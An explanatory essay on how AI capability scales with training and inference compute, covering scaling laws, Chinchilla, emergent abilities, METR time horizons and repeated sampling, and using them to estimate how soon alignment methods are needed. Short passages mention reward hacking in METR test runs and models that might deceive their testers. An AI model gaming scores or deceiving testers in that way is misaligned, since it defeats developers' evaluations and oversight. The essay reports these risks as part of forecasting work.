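# How AI capability grows with training and inference compute, and what that means for when alignment must be ready

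## What scaling means and why it sets a date for alignment

Scaling an AI system means making it more capable by using more computation. Developers can use more computation to train a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, and the finished model can use more each time it works on a task. Researchers have found that performance rises along fairly regular curves in both cases, and forecasters use those curves to estimate when AI systems will reach a given level of ability.

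Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, including when nobody checks. A flaw in a weak system is usually a nuisance that its developers can find and fix, but the same flaw in a much stronger system might do serious harm before anyone could step in. So the faster scaling raises capability, the less time researchers have to work on alignment.

### From a training run to an answer

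A model with 100 billion parameters has 100 billion adjustable numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Its training begins with pretraining, in which it processes a very large body of text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts each next token. A training program compares each prediction with the actual token and adjusts every parameter slightly to make that token more likely. The online chapter *Scaling Laws* estimates that a person who read a book every day for 70 years would get through about 2.5 billion tokens. If the model trains on ten trillion tokens, it processes about 4,000 times as much.

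At this stage the model is good at continuing text but not yet very useful for doing a job. Developers then train it with reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks such as maths problems or programming jobs, a grader scores each attempt, and the training program makes the behaviour that earned high scores more likely. Models that learn through RL to write out a long chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning before an answer, are called reasoning models. Training compute is all the computation used in pretraining and RL. Its unit is the FLOP (floating-point operation), a single addition or multiplication.

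After training, the parameters normally stay fixed. Inference compute is the computation the model then uses to respond to a user's task, producing its answer one token at a time. The amount grows if the model reasons at greater length, makes several attempts, or works as an agent that runs programs and reads the results. Users and testers usually cap it with a token budget, the most tokens a model may read and write on one attempt. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, contrasts the economics of training and inference compute. Training compute is a large up-front cost that improves every later answer, while inference compute improves only the current answer but can be saved for hard or valuable questions.

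### Counting the computation

Two rules of thumb cover most cases. As a token passes forward through the model, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes two FLOP per parameter. Training needs a backward pass as well, to work out how the parameters should change. *CWM*, a paper on an open code-writing model, explains why this pass costs about twice as much as the forward one: the program has to compute gradients (directions of change) for the weights and also for the inputs to each layer. Two plus four gives six FLOP per parameter per training token, as *CWM* (2025) sets out. In symbols, with N parameters:

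- pretraining compute ≈ 6 × N × training tokens
- inference compute ≈ 2 × N × generated tokens

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used the same approximations, and *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) still counts two FLOP per parameter for each token in the forward pass.

Pretraining the model above, with 10^11 parameters and 10^13 training tokens, takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP. If the model then writes a million tokens on one hard problem, about ten books' worth of text and mostly chain of thought, that takes 2 × 10^11 × 10^6 = 2 × 10^17 FLOP. Thirty million such answers take as much compute as the training run, so a company that served a million of them a day would use that much in a month.

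The rules are rough, especially for long answers, because they leave out attention, the operation through which a model relates each token to the earlier ones. The compute attention needs grows with the length of the text. Kaplan and colleagues could ignore it because their models mostly saw 1,024 tokens at a time. In their fuller formula, the extra compute as a share of the simple figure is the length of the text divided by twelve times the width of the model. For a plain model of 10^11 parameters with 80 layers and a width of 10,000, attention doubles the compute at around 120,000 tokens. If the model kept a whole million-token answer in view, the answer would take about nine times the simple figure, and some three million such answers would match the training run. Developers have designs that reduce this compute, and agents often work through long tasks in shorter stretches, so the true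 number depends on the system. Many models also activate only some of their parameters for each token, in which case N should count only the active ones. RL uses compute at both the inference and training rates, since the model has to write its attempts before it can learn from them.

### Power laws and log-linear curves

In a power law, multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor multiplies another by a fixed factor. Suppose a model's error is 4.0 and each tenfold increase in training compute multiplies it by 0.9. Three such increases lower the error to 3.6, 3.24 and then 2.92. Each step takes ten times as much compute as the one before and lowers the error by slightly less. Kaplan and colleagues measured a power law for model size, in which doubling the parameters multiplied the error by about 0.95 as long as training data was plentiful.

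Zhao writes the general form with a floor:

L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

Here C is compute (or parameters, or data), L∞ is the error that no amount of C removes, and α sets how fast the rest of the error shrinks as C grows. Subtracting L∞ from the total error and plotting the result against C on logarithmic axes gives a straight line with slope −α.

In a log-linear relation, each tenfold increase in compute adds a fixed amount to the result, whereas in a power law it multiplies the result by a fixed factor. For example, a model might solve 20% of a set of problems with a limit of 10,000 tokens, 30% with 100,000 and 40% with a million. According to *Scaling Laws*, the share of software bugs that a model fixes rises in roughly this way with the number of attempts, and its accuracy in competition maths rises with the length of its reasoning. Percentages like these cannot exceed 100, so the trend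 must eventually level off.

On both curves, steady exponential growth in computation yields fairly steady progress, so people can extrapolate them to calendar dates. The curves are empirical regularities rather than laws of nature. Zhao stresses that researchers measure them within a controlled family of experiments, and that a fit can hold over several orders of magnitude and then fail when good data runs short or the test changes.

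### Four measures of capability

The error in the examples above is the loss, the most basic measure of a model's performance. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the token that actually came next, averaged over all the tokens in a test text. A model with a loss of 2.0 (in natural logarithms) is on average about as uncertain as someone choosing among seven equally likely tokens. Loss is precise and changes smoothly, but it is comparable only between models that read the same text split into tokens in the same way. It also doesn't directly show what work a model can do.

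A benchmark score, the share of a fixed set of tasks that a model gets right, is closer to that. But benchmarks saturate. Models soon score near the maximum, researchers write a harder test, and the new scores don't continue the old trend line. A high score also may not mean that a model is useful. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* notes that by 2018 language models were beating people on a reading-comprehension benchmark but were still useless for most tasks.

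The time horizon puts tasks of very different difficulty on one scale, the time a skilled person needs for them. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). For most tasks, METR pays professionals to do them and takes the average of their successful times as the task's length. It then has an AI agent try each task six times and fits an S-shaped curve that gives the agent's chance of success at any task length. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon comes from the same curve and is shorter.

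METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents usually finish several times faster. The figure does not extend to every two-hour job, because the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, a program can check the results, and the people who set the times were new to the project, as a freelancer would be. The estimates also become very uncertain once a model solves most of the longest tasks. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) notes that METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, and METR later marked all estimates above 16 hours as unreliable. A November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues,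 2026), introduced a new set of tests.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, deals with saturation differently, by combining many models' scores on many benchmarks to estimate how able each model is and how hard each benchmark is. This puts two models on one scale even if they were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks. The points have no meaning outside the scale, so the index is useful for comparing rates of progress but doesn't convey well what a model can do. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic keeps its own version, which METR used in 2026 to judge how quickly the company's models were improving.

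### How much time is left

None of these measures shows whether a model is aligned. A model may complete a task in a way its developers never wanted, and METR has to check its own test runs for "reward hacks", in which an agent gets the score without doing the task. More compute can make a model better at reward hacking as well as at the task itself.

An alignment method must work before AI systems become capable enough for its failure to be dangerous or irreversible. Developers can learn from earlier failures, but they may not get a second attempt after that point. The schedule tightens further if AI systems are by then helping to build their successors. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez describes how each model that speeds up research brings the next one sooner and leaves less time to verify that it is safe.

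People disagree about how near that level is. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, who saw a reasonable chance of a mass-casualty disaster or the overthrow of a government within six months. The magazine also reports that most people in the AI safety community expect such risks to be a few years away, and that many of the community's premises are hotly contested. Because the estimates differ, Zvi's advice in *Quickly, There's No Time* seems sound. He considers a plan bad if it needs the crucial events to wait until after 2027, and also if it fails when they take longer.

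Time horizons allow a simple estimate. If the horizon doubles at a constant rate, it grows as the present horizon × 2^(time / doubling time). Setting that equal to some threshold and solving for time gives:

time left = doubling time × log2(threshold horizon / present horizon)

As an illustration, let the present horizon be 16 hours, or two working days, and the threshold 160 hours, about a working month. The ratio is 10, and log2(10) is 3.32, so the horizon has to double a little over three times. At four months per doubling that takes about 13 months, and at seven months per doubling about 23. (METR's first estimate was seven months, and more recent ones are nearer four.)

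The present horizon depends partly on how many tokens and how much time METR allows its agents, so each figure applies to a model with a particular budget. If a larger token budget doubled the horizon to 32 hours, the estimate would shorten by one doubling time without anyone having trained a new model.

The choice of tasks matters just as much. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, puts the newest models' time horizon at about a working week on METR's updated tasks. The figure is far lower on real research jobs inside a company. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's agents succeeded on 46% of two-to-four-hour jobs in October 2026, which would put their 50% horizon at about three hours. The table applies the formula to each case, using the 160-hour threshold throughout.

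| Present horizon | Doublings needed | Time left at 4 months per doubling | Time left at 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours (the illustration) | 3.3 | 13 months | 23 months |
| 32 hours (same model, larger token budget) | 2.3 | 9 months | 16 months |
| 40 hours (a working week on METR's tasks) | 2.0 | 8 months | 14 months |
| 3 hours (real research jobs at OpenAI) | 5.7 | 23 months | 40 months |

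The time in the last row may still be too short. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons are growing more slowly on real work than on benchmarks, so it's possible that neither doubling time applies to real work.

Errors in the human task times also affect the date. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried, but that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. If the threshold is set in true working hours, such an error would move the date it is reached by about five months at the faster rate and eight at the slower. A change of pace would also move the date. If each doubling took a tenth less time than the one before, the 13 months would shrink to just under 12.

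The threshold is the least certain number in the estimate, because nobody has measured the horizon at which a failure of alignment becomes dangerous. Since the date depends on the logarithm of the threshold, doubling the threshold delays the date by only one doubling time. But danger may depend on abilities that the horizon barely captures. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If a system needs that kind of judgement to do irreversible harm, models could reach a long horizon on checkable tasks well before they become dangerous.

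Whatever the threshold, researchers need their method before the date the formula gives, because developers must still test it and build it into training. If that took six months, researchers would have only seven of the illustration's 13 months to find the method.

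## 2020 to 2023: training compute predicts how well a model predicts text

Forecasts based on time horizons extend a trend across a few dozen models that differ in many ways. The link between training compute and loss is better supported, because researchers can train hundreds of small models that differ only in size or in the amount of training text, and compare their losses. By 2023 they understood the link well enough to predict a large model's loss before it finished training, but predicting what the model would be able to do was much harder.

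### Three power laws

Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers, the kind of neural network behind nearly all large language models, on about 20 million web pages that Reddit users had recommended. The smallest model had 768 parameters and the largest 1.5 billion, not counting those that store the vocabulary. The training sets ran from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. Whenever a single factor held the models back, the loss L followed a power law in that factor:

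- parameters: L ∝ N^(−0.076), so ten times the parameters lowers the loss by 16%
- training tokens: L ∝ D^(−0.095), so ten times the text lowers it by 20%
- compute, for the best choice of model size: L ∝ C^(−0.050), so ten times the compute lowers it by 11%

The relation for compute held over eight orders of magnitude. The model's design mattered little by comparison. When Kaplan and colleagues changed the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40, the loss changed by only a few per cent. The loss was higher on books and Wikipedia than on web pages, but the gap stayed roughly constant as the loss on web pages fell. A developer could therefore expect a bigger training run to produce a better model, even without a better design.

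Kaplan and colleagues also estimated how to divide extra training compute between a larger model and more text. In their fits, the best model size grew as C^0.73, where C is training compute, and the amount of text only as C^0.27, so they advised putting most of any extra compute into a larger model. Developers largely did so. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and Microsoft and Nvidia's Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion, but all three trained on about 300 billion tokens.

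### Chinchilla and the balance between size and text

Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, concluded that these models were far too large for the text they had seen. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the best split between size and text by three methods:

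- They trained each size of model for four different lengths of time and picked out, for every level of compute, the run with the lowest loss. The best size grew as C^0.50.
- They fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes on each. A model that is too small can't absorb enough, and one that is too large uses up the budget before it has read enough, so the loss traces a valley with the best size at the bottom. That size grew as C^0.49.
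- They fitted one formula to the final losses of all the runs. The best size grew as C^0.46.

All three exponents are far below Kaplan's 0.73. For a tenfold increase in compute, Kaplan recommended making the model about 5.5 times larger and the training text 1.8 times longer. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both by a factor of about 3.2.

Their formula for the loss is:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

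The reported values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. E is the lowest loss any model could reach, and it is above zero because nobody can predict every next word of natural writing. The other two terms are the extra loss from having a finite model (N parameters) and a finite amount of training text (D tokens). Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so with a fixed compute budget a developer can reduce one of these terms only by increasing the other.

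Hoffmann and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers lower it gradually over a run, and a model reaches its best loss only near the end of that schedule. Kaplan's standard schedule lasted 250,000 steps, or about 130 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues argue that a loss measured early in such a run is worse than the model would have reached with a schedule of the right length. This would have made short training look less effective than it was, favouring small models trained for longer at small budgets, where runs are short. The bias would have faded at larger budgets, so the best model size would have seemed to grow faster with compute than it really did. Many of Kaplan's models also had under 100 million parameters, and Hoffmann and colleagues found that the trend bends slightly as models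 grow. Porian and colleagues disputed the learning-rate explanation in 2024. They found that the Chinchilla result did not require lowering the rate over a run, and traced the gap to other details, such as Kaplan's leaving the last layer out of the compute count.

To test their advice, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about the same compute as Gopher, which was four times as large. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0%. It also did better on 58 of 62 tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied tests. The team had also improved some details of the training procedure, which may explain part of the gain. But in a smaller test with matched settings, a model with 2.8 billion parameters still beat one with 4.7 billion. The larger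 model was close to the size that Kaplan's rule recommended for that amount of compute.

The formula itself needed a correction. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the data for 240 of the runs from the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart. They found that the original constants fitted these runs badly and implied a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, even though Chinchilla used 20 and the other two methods supported 20. The program that fitted the constants had stopped too early, as one of Hoffmann's lead authors confirmed, and rounding in the published paper made the fit worse. The refitted formula is:

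L(N, D) = 1.817 + 482 / N^0.348 + 2085 / D^0.366

It gives about 20 tokens per parameter, so all three methods now agree. The main advice survived the error.

That ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that many developers now train small models on far more text than the ratio recommends, because small models are cheaper to run.

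### What ten times more compute does to the loss

A developer with ten times Chinchilla's compute can make both the model and the training text √10, or about 3.16, times larger. In the refitted formula, this shrinks the penalty for limited model size to 10^(−0.348/2) = 0.67 of its old value, and the penalty for limited text to 10^(−0.366/2) = 0.66. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore removes about a third of the loss that is still removable. The table applies this calculation to compute levels above and below Chinchilla's.

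| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Training tokens | Loss | Loss above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 × 10^21 | 7 billion | 140 billion | 2.17 | 0.36 |
| 5.9 × 10^22 | 22 billion | 440 billion | 2.05 | 0.24 |
| 5.9 × 10^23 (Chinchilla) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.97 | 0.16 |
| 5.9 × 10^24 | 220 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.92 | 0.10 |
| 5.9 × 10^25 | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.89 | 0.07 |

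The gains look tiny when measured by total loss. The step up from Chinchilla lowers the loss by less than 3%. The model's average uncertainty falls from the equivalent of choosing among 7.2 equally likely tokens to choosing among 6.8. Hoffmann's published constants give a somewhat larger drop in loss for the same step, from 1.94 to 1.86.

Most of the table is extrapolated, because the largest model used in the fit had 16 billion parameters. The floor is also uncertain. Its standard error, which Besiroglu and colleagues put at 0.03, is nearly as large as the improvement between the last two rows. The constants apply to one kind of model trained on one mixture of text, and better data or a better training method can give a lower loss for the same compute.

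But a small change in loss may come with a large change in ability. The formula gives a loss of 2.00 for a model with Gopher's size and training text, only 0.03 above Chinchilla's, yet Chinchilla scored nearly eight points higher on MMLU. By the same formula, following the old advice wasted about half of Gopher's compute, because a model with a better balance between size and amount of training text could have reached the same loss with the other half.

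### Predicting GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a test of such predictions on a then-frontier model. OpenAI fitted a power law with a floor to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after training began, the company used the curve to predict GPT-4's final loss on internal code that was not in the training data. The prediction was very accurate. However, OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's size or training compute, so outsiders can't check the fit or apply it to other models.

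The company also predicted part of GPT-4's score on HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems. For each problem, the pass rate is the share of a model's attempts that succeed. OpenAI found an approximate power law for the logarithm of the pass rate, averaged over problems:

−average of log(pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

OpenAI sorted the problems into six groups by difficulty. Before GPT-4 finished training, it recorded predictions based on models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The predictions were very accurate for the one group it showed in detail and almost as accurate for most of the others, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

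OpenAI left the 15 hardest problems out of these groups. A pass rate near zero is very hard to estimate, and the method works only if smaller models solve a problem at least occasionally. Suppose that each tenfold increase in compute halves the negative logarithm of the pass rate on some problem. If the smallest model has a pass rate of 0.1%, the next four would have pass rates of about 3%, 18%, 42% and 65%. Someone who gave each model 20 attempts would probably see no successes from the first and perhaps one from the second, then about four, eight and 13. The ability would seem to appear suddenly, even though the pass rate had risen smoothly and predictably.

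### Do abilities appear suddenly?

A year before GPT-4, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) listed dozens of abilities that seemed to appear this way. The paper called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and concluded that nobody could have predicted such abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores.

One of their examples is arithmetic with two- or three-digit numbers. Versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, and then the score jumped. On MMLU, models trained with about 10^22 FLOP or less did no better than guessing, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10^23 did far better. Another example is a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 and Chinchilla both did no better than chance, and GPT-3's developers suspected that its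 design or training objective was at fault. Then Google's PaLM, which had the same basic design but was trained with 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, beat chance.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and earns a point only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right 60% of the time gets the whole answer right 0.6% of the time (0.6^10). At 70%, 80% and 90% per token, the figures are 3%, 11% and 35%. Per-token accuracy improves in equal steps, while the score stays near zero and then rises steeply. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), the three researchers redrew many of the curves with continuous measures and found mostly smooth improvement, but they accepted that some real jumps could exist.

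Wei and colleagues had noticed part of this. On six emergent tasks from BIG-Bench, the loss on the correct answers was already improving across small models whose scores looked random. But they didn't think scoring could be the whole explanation, because abilities also emerged on classification tasks, where a model doesn't have to get a long answer completely right.

Later experiments support them on that point. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) measured the probability that models gave to the correct choice on MMLU and on C-Eval, a similar benchmark in Chinese. Although this measure is continuous, it began to improve only when the pretraining loss fell below a certain level. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports a different kind of jump in small models that learned to add numbers. Their results on longer sums fell into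 two separate clusters, even with a continuous measure of error. If individual training runs split like this, the average over many runs can rise smoothly even though each model either has the ability or lacks it.

Multiple-choice scores are also hard to predict because, as *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) explains, they depend on the probability a model gives to the wrong choices as well as the right one. A model may raise the right answer from 10% to 20% and still get the question wrong because a wrong answer has risen from 5% to 25%. Predicting the score requires predicting how the probability of every choice changes, which the overall loss does not show.

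The reply by Schaeffer and his colleagues holds for many of the original examples, and it is useful in practice because a finer measure can give early warning. But jumps in performance can still be surprising, because many real tasks are all-or-nothing. A cyberattack that needs ten steps in a row fails if any one step fails, so a model's success rate could stay close to zero for years and then climb within one or two generations. A narrower version of the claim by Wei and colleagues therefore still holds. When smaller models almost always fail a task, their scores are a poor guide to when a larger model will succeed, whether or not anything inside the model changes abruptly.

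### The best score that a given amount of compute allows

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, approached the problem from the other end. Instead of following one family of models as it grew, they asked how well the best models do at each level of pretraining compute. They combined about 5,000 existing test results with some 2,400 new ones, mostly for open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download), from 2022 to March 2026. These were finished models rather than ones fresh from pretraining. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted a curve meant to have 98% of the models on or below it:

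attainable score = y0 + S × σ(a + b × log10 C), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The score starts near y0 in weak models, rises almost log-linearly, and levels off at y0 + S in strong ones. The same smooth curve can therefore make an ability seem to emerge at its low end and a benchmark saturate at its high end.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Attainable score at 10^24 FLOP | Did the curve hold for later models? |
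|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | following explicit instructions | 83% | mostly |
| BBH | varied reasoning tasks | 70% | yes |
| MMLU-Pro | knowledge of many subjects | 56% | yes |
| MATH Level 5 | hard competition maths | 54% | no, it moved up |
| MUSR | reasoning about long stories | 54% | yes |
| GPQA | graduate-level science | 42% | yes |

Zhang and colleagues filled the last column by dividing the models on a public leaderboard into four periods, fitting each curve on one period and testing it on the next. On four of the benchmarks, the share of newer models under the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. On MATH Level 5, too many newer models scored above the curve.

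This test is easier than it may seem. The last three periods lasted only three months each, and the team compared models only within a range of compute that both periods covered, so the results don't show that the curves extend to larger training runs. The S-shaped curve was off by 2.2 points on average, against 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute. Accounting for compute therefore helps, but most models would fall below any high line. The new test results are stronger evidence because they include models from up to a year after the leaderboard closed in March 2025. The old curves still marked the upper limit for nearly all of them, again with maths as the main exception.

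Zhang and colleagues also estimated how the attainable score depends on model size and date. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the attainable score on MATH Level 5, a maths benchmark, rose from 3% to 94% between the earliest and latest dates in their data. On MMLU-Pro it rose from 15% to 52%, and larger models kept a clear lead. A plausible reason is that knowledge takes up room in the parameters, whereas better training can improve a small model's reasoning.

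Some of the gain in maths probably still came from compute. Training a model with 13 billion parameters takes about 2 × 10^22 FLOP at 20 tokens per parameter, but 10^24 on 13 trillion tokens, fifty times as much. The maths curve moved up mainly among models with a lot of pretraining compute. The horizontal axis also leaves out reinforcement learning and the compute a model uses to answer, both of which can improve maths results.

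### What "roughly" means

Capability scales roughly with compute, and the relationship is most exact for loss. If the training method stays the same and the developer balances model size against the amount of training text, ten times more compute cuts the reducible loss by about a third, and a good team can predict the result from training runs thousands of times smaller.

Compute limits the benchmark scores developers can reach with the methods of the time, and many models fall well short of that limit. Zhang and colleagues found that base models, before any later training, often scored lower than others trained with less compute. They also found that three underlying factors account for about 95% of the variation in scores across benchmarks, and only one of the three rises steadily with pretraining compute. A forecast that turns compute into a single level of ability misses whatever the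 other two measure. The limit can also move when methods improve, slowly for knowledge and very fast for maths.

Compute can at best roughly predict the order in which models will gain a particular ability that none yet has. A larger model will probably gain it before a smaller one, but the curves don't show how large the model has to be. This is the weakest part of the evidence and the part that matters most for alignment, because the dangerous abilities are likely to be ones that today's models almost never show. A developer can know its next model's loss before training ends without knowing whether the model will be able to carry out a long cyberattack or deceive its testers.

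Testers can narrow the gap by measuring very low success rates in smaller models, but that takes many attempts. If a model succeeds once in a thousand tries, testers need about 3,000 tries to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. At the rate in the earlier illustration, a model with a thousand times more compute would succeed 42% of the time.

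## 2021 to 2024: inference compute can replace some training compute

Repeated tries can reveal a rare ability to testers, and a user who makes enough of them will probably get the job done. Extra inference compute can therefore give a small model some of the abilities of a larger one. Between 2021 and 2024, several groups measured how much training compute it can replace. On many tasks, a developer can train with a tenth of the compute and get the same performance by using 10 to 100 times as much inference compute per answer. This fails when the smaller model can't solve a task at all, or when nobody can tell which of its answers is right.

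### An exchange rate from a board game

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured the trade-off between training and inference compute in Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing tokens and the first to connect their two sides of the board wins. The players were neural networks trained with AlphaZero, a method in which a network learns a game by playing against itself. Before each move, the program searches a tree of possible continuations, and the network evaluates each position, or node, in the tree. Searching more nodes takes more inference compute.

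Jones trained about 200 networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, saved 2,800 snapshots during training, and had the snapshots play each other. Between random and perfect play, each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 points of Elo, the rating system used in chess. At that rate, a player with twice its opponent's compute wins about two games in three. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports similar curves for training compute in Connect Four and Pentago.

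All the networks searched 64 nodes per move during training. Jones then varied the search at play time from 1 node to 512 and looked for combinations of training and search that played equally well on the 9×9 board. Ten times more training compute made up for about 15 times less search. The trade ended at a single node, the smallest possible search.

The result surprised Jones, who had thought of inference as needing much less compute than training. Jones's explanation is that a search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve the network's play in every position that might come up. The same difference makes the trade attractive for language models, because even a million-token answer takes only a tiny fraction of the training compute.

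### How far the trade goes

Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, repeated the Hex analysis and found that the rate at which search can replace training depends on the players' skill. Replacing ten times more training took about 40 times more search among weak players, while replacing about 40 times more training took only 13 times more search among strong ones. The tradeoff disappeared at perfect play.

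They also examined data from language models and estimated what extra inference compute could replace in models like GPT-4:

| Kind of task | Increase in inference compute | Training compute saved |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks, unless they need specific facts or very particular skills | 10 to 100 times | about 10 times |
| Tasks that involve step-by-step reasoning or split into easier parts | 100 to 1,000 times | about 100 times |
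| Tasks with cheap checking and cheap failures | 100,000 to 1,000,000 times | 1,000 to 10,000 times |

The last row is the least certain. Villalobos and Atkinson found such a wide range only in programming and formal mathematics, and they got it by extending a fitted curve to twice the range of its data. On an easier maths benchmark, extra attempts eventually stopped helping. The limits for the other rows are firmer. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* also puts the useful range at a few orders of magnitude at most, with diminishing returns beyond it. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* uses the same evidence to estimate that ten times more inference compute is often worth about 3 to 10 times more pretraining.

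A hundredfold saving in training compute is about the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-3. On some tasks, a developer might therefore get the performance of its next model from its current one by using more inference compute. It could not offer this to millions of customers, because it would have to pay for the extra compute on every use. Villalobos and Atkinson expected companies to sell versions that use little inference compute and to keep stronger ones for a few customers or for their own AI research. A dangerous ability could therefore first appear inside a company, when someone runs an existing model with more inference compute. Testers can look for such abilities by using far more inference compute than an ordinary customer would.

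### Trying again

The simplest way to use more inference compute is to let the model make several attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem on 1% of attempts has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts and a 95% chance in 300. If it succeeds on 0.01% of attempts, 300 attempts give it only a 3% chance.

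*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured coverage, the share of problems a model solves in at least one attempt, on five maths and programming benchmarks. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software problems from GitHub, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with one attempt.

On the other four benchmarks, Brown and colleagues made up to 10,000 attempts per problem, and coverage often rose almost log-linearly. This is much slower than the formula above because the formula describes one problem, while a benchmark contains problems of very different difficulty. Suppose a quarter of the problems have a success chance of 10% per attempt, a quarter 1%, a quarter 0.1% and a quarter 0.01%. Ten attempts solve most of the easiest group, a hundred solve most of the next, and so on, so each tenfold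 increase in attempts adds about the same number of solved problems.

Brown and colleagues fitted the rise with a formula borrowed from OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's pass rate:

coverage ≈ exp(a × k^b)

Both constants are negative. A curve through the two SWE-bench figures has a = −1.84 and b = −0.21, and it predicts 27% coverage with five attempts, compared with a measured 29.6%. The fit was worse on some other benchmarks, and Brown and colleagues consider these curves less exact than the ones for training.

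Several attempts with a cheap model can also cost less than one attempt with an expensive model. Five attempts per problem with the DeepSeek model cost $10.80 for all of SWE-bench Lite. One attempt per problem cost $39 with GPT-4o, which solved 24.0%, and $51 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which solved 26.7%. Which model size works better depends on the task. With equal inference compute, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model had higher coverage than the 70-billion-parameter one on three maths benchmarks, but the larger model nearly always did better on competitive programming.

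More attempts also can't help when a model's chance of solving a problem on each attempt is practically zero. None of the eight models in the Pythia family solved any competitive programming problems in 10,000 attempts, perhaps because they had seen little code in training. With the same number of attempts, a Pythia model with only 160 million parameters raised its coverage of MATH, a benchmark of competition math problems, from 0.27% to 57%. A model's average score on a benchmark doesn't show whether more attempts will help. If a model solves 10% of problems on its first attempt, it may have a 10% chance on every problem, in which case 22 attempts would solve about 90% of them. Or it may always solve one problem in ten and never solve the rest, in which case more attempts won't help.

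### Recognising the right answer

Coverage counts a problem as solved if any attempt is correct, but to benefit from that, a user has to know which attempt it is. A proof checker can identify a correct formal proof, and a test suite can usually identify a correct program, but many tasks have no similar check.

On MATH, Brown and colleagues tried three ways of choosing among a model's answers without knowing the solution: taking the most common answer, taking the answer that a reward model (a model trained to rate answers) scored highest, and holding a vote weighted by those scores. As attempts per problem increased from 100 to 10,000, the share of problems that the 8-billion-parameter Llama solved at least once rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. With the best of the three methods, the share for which the chosen answer was right rose from 40.5% to 41.4%. Choosing the most common answer fails when the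 right answer turns up once in a hundred attempts and some wrong answer turns up more often.

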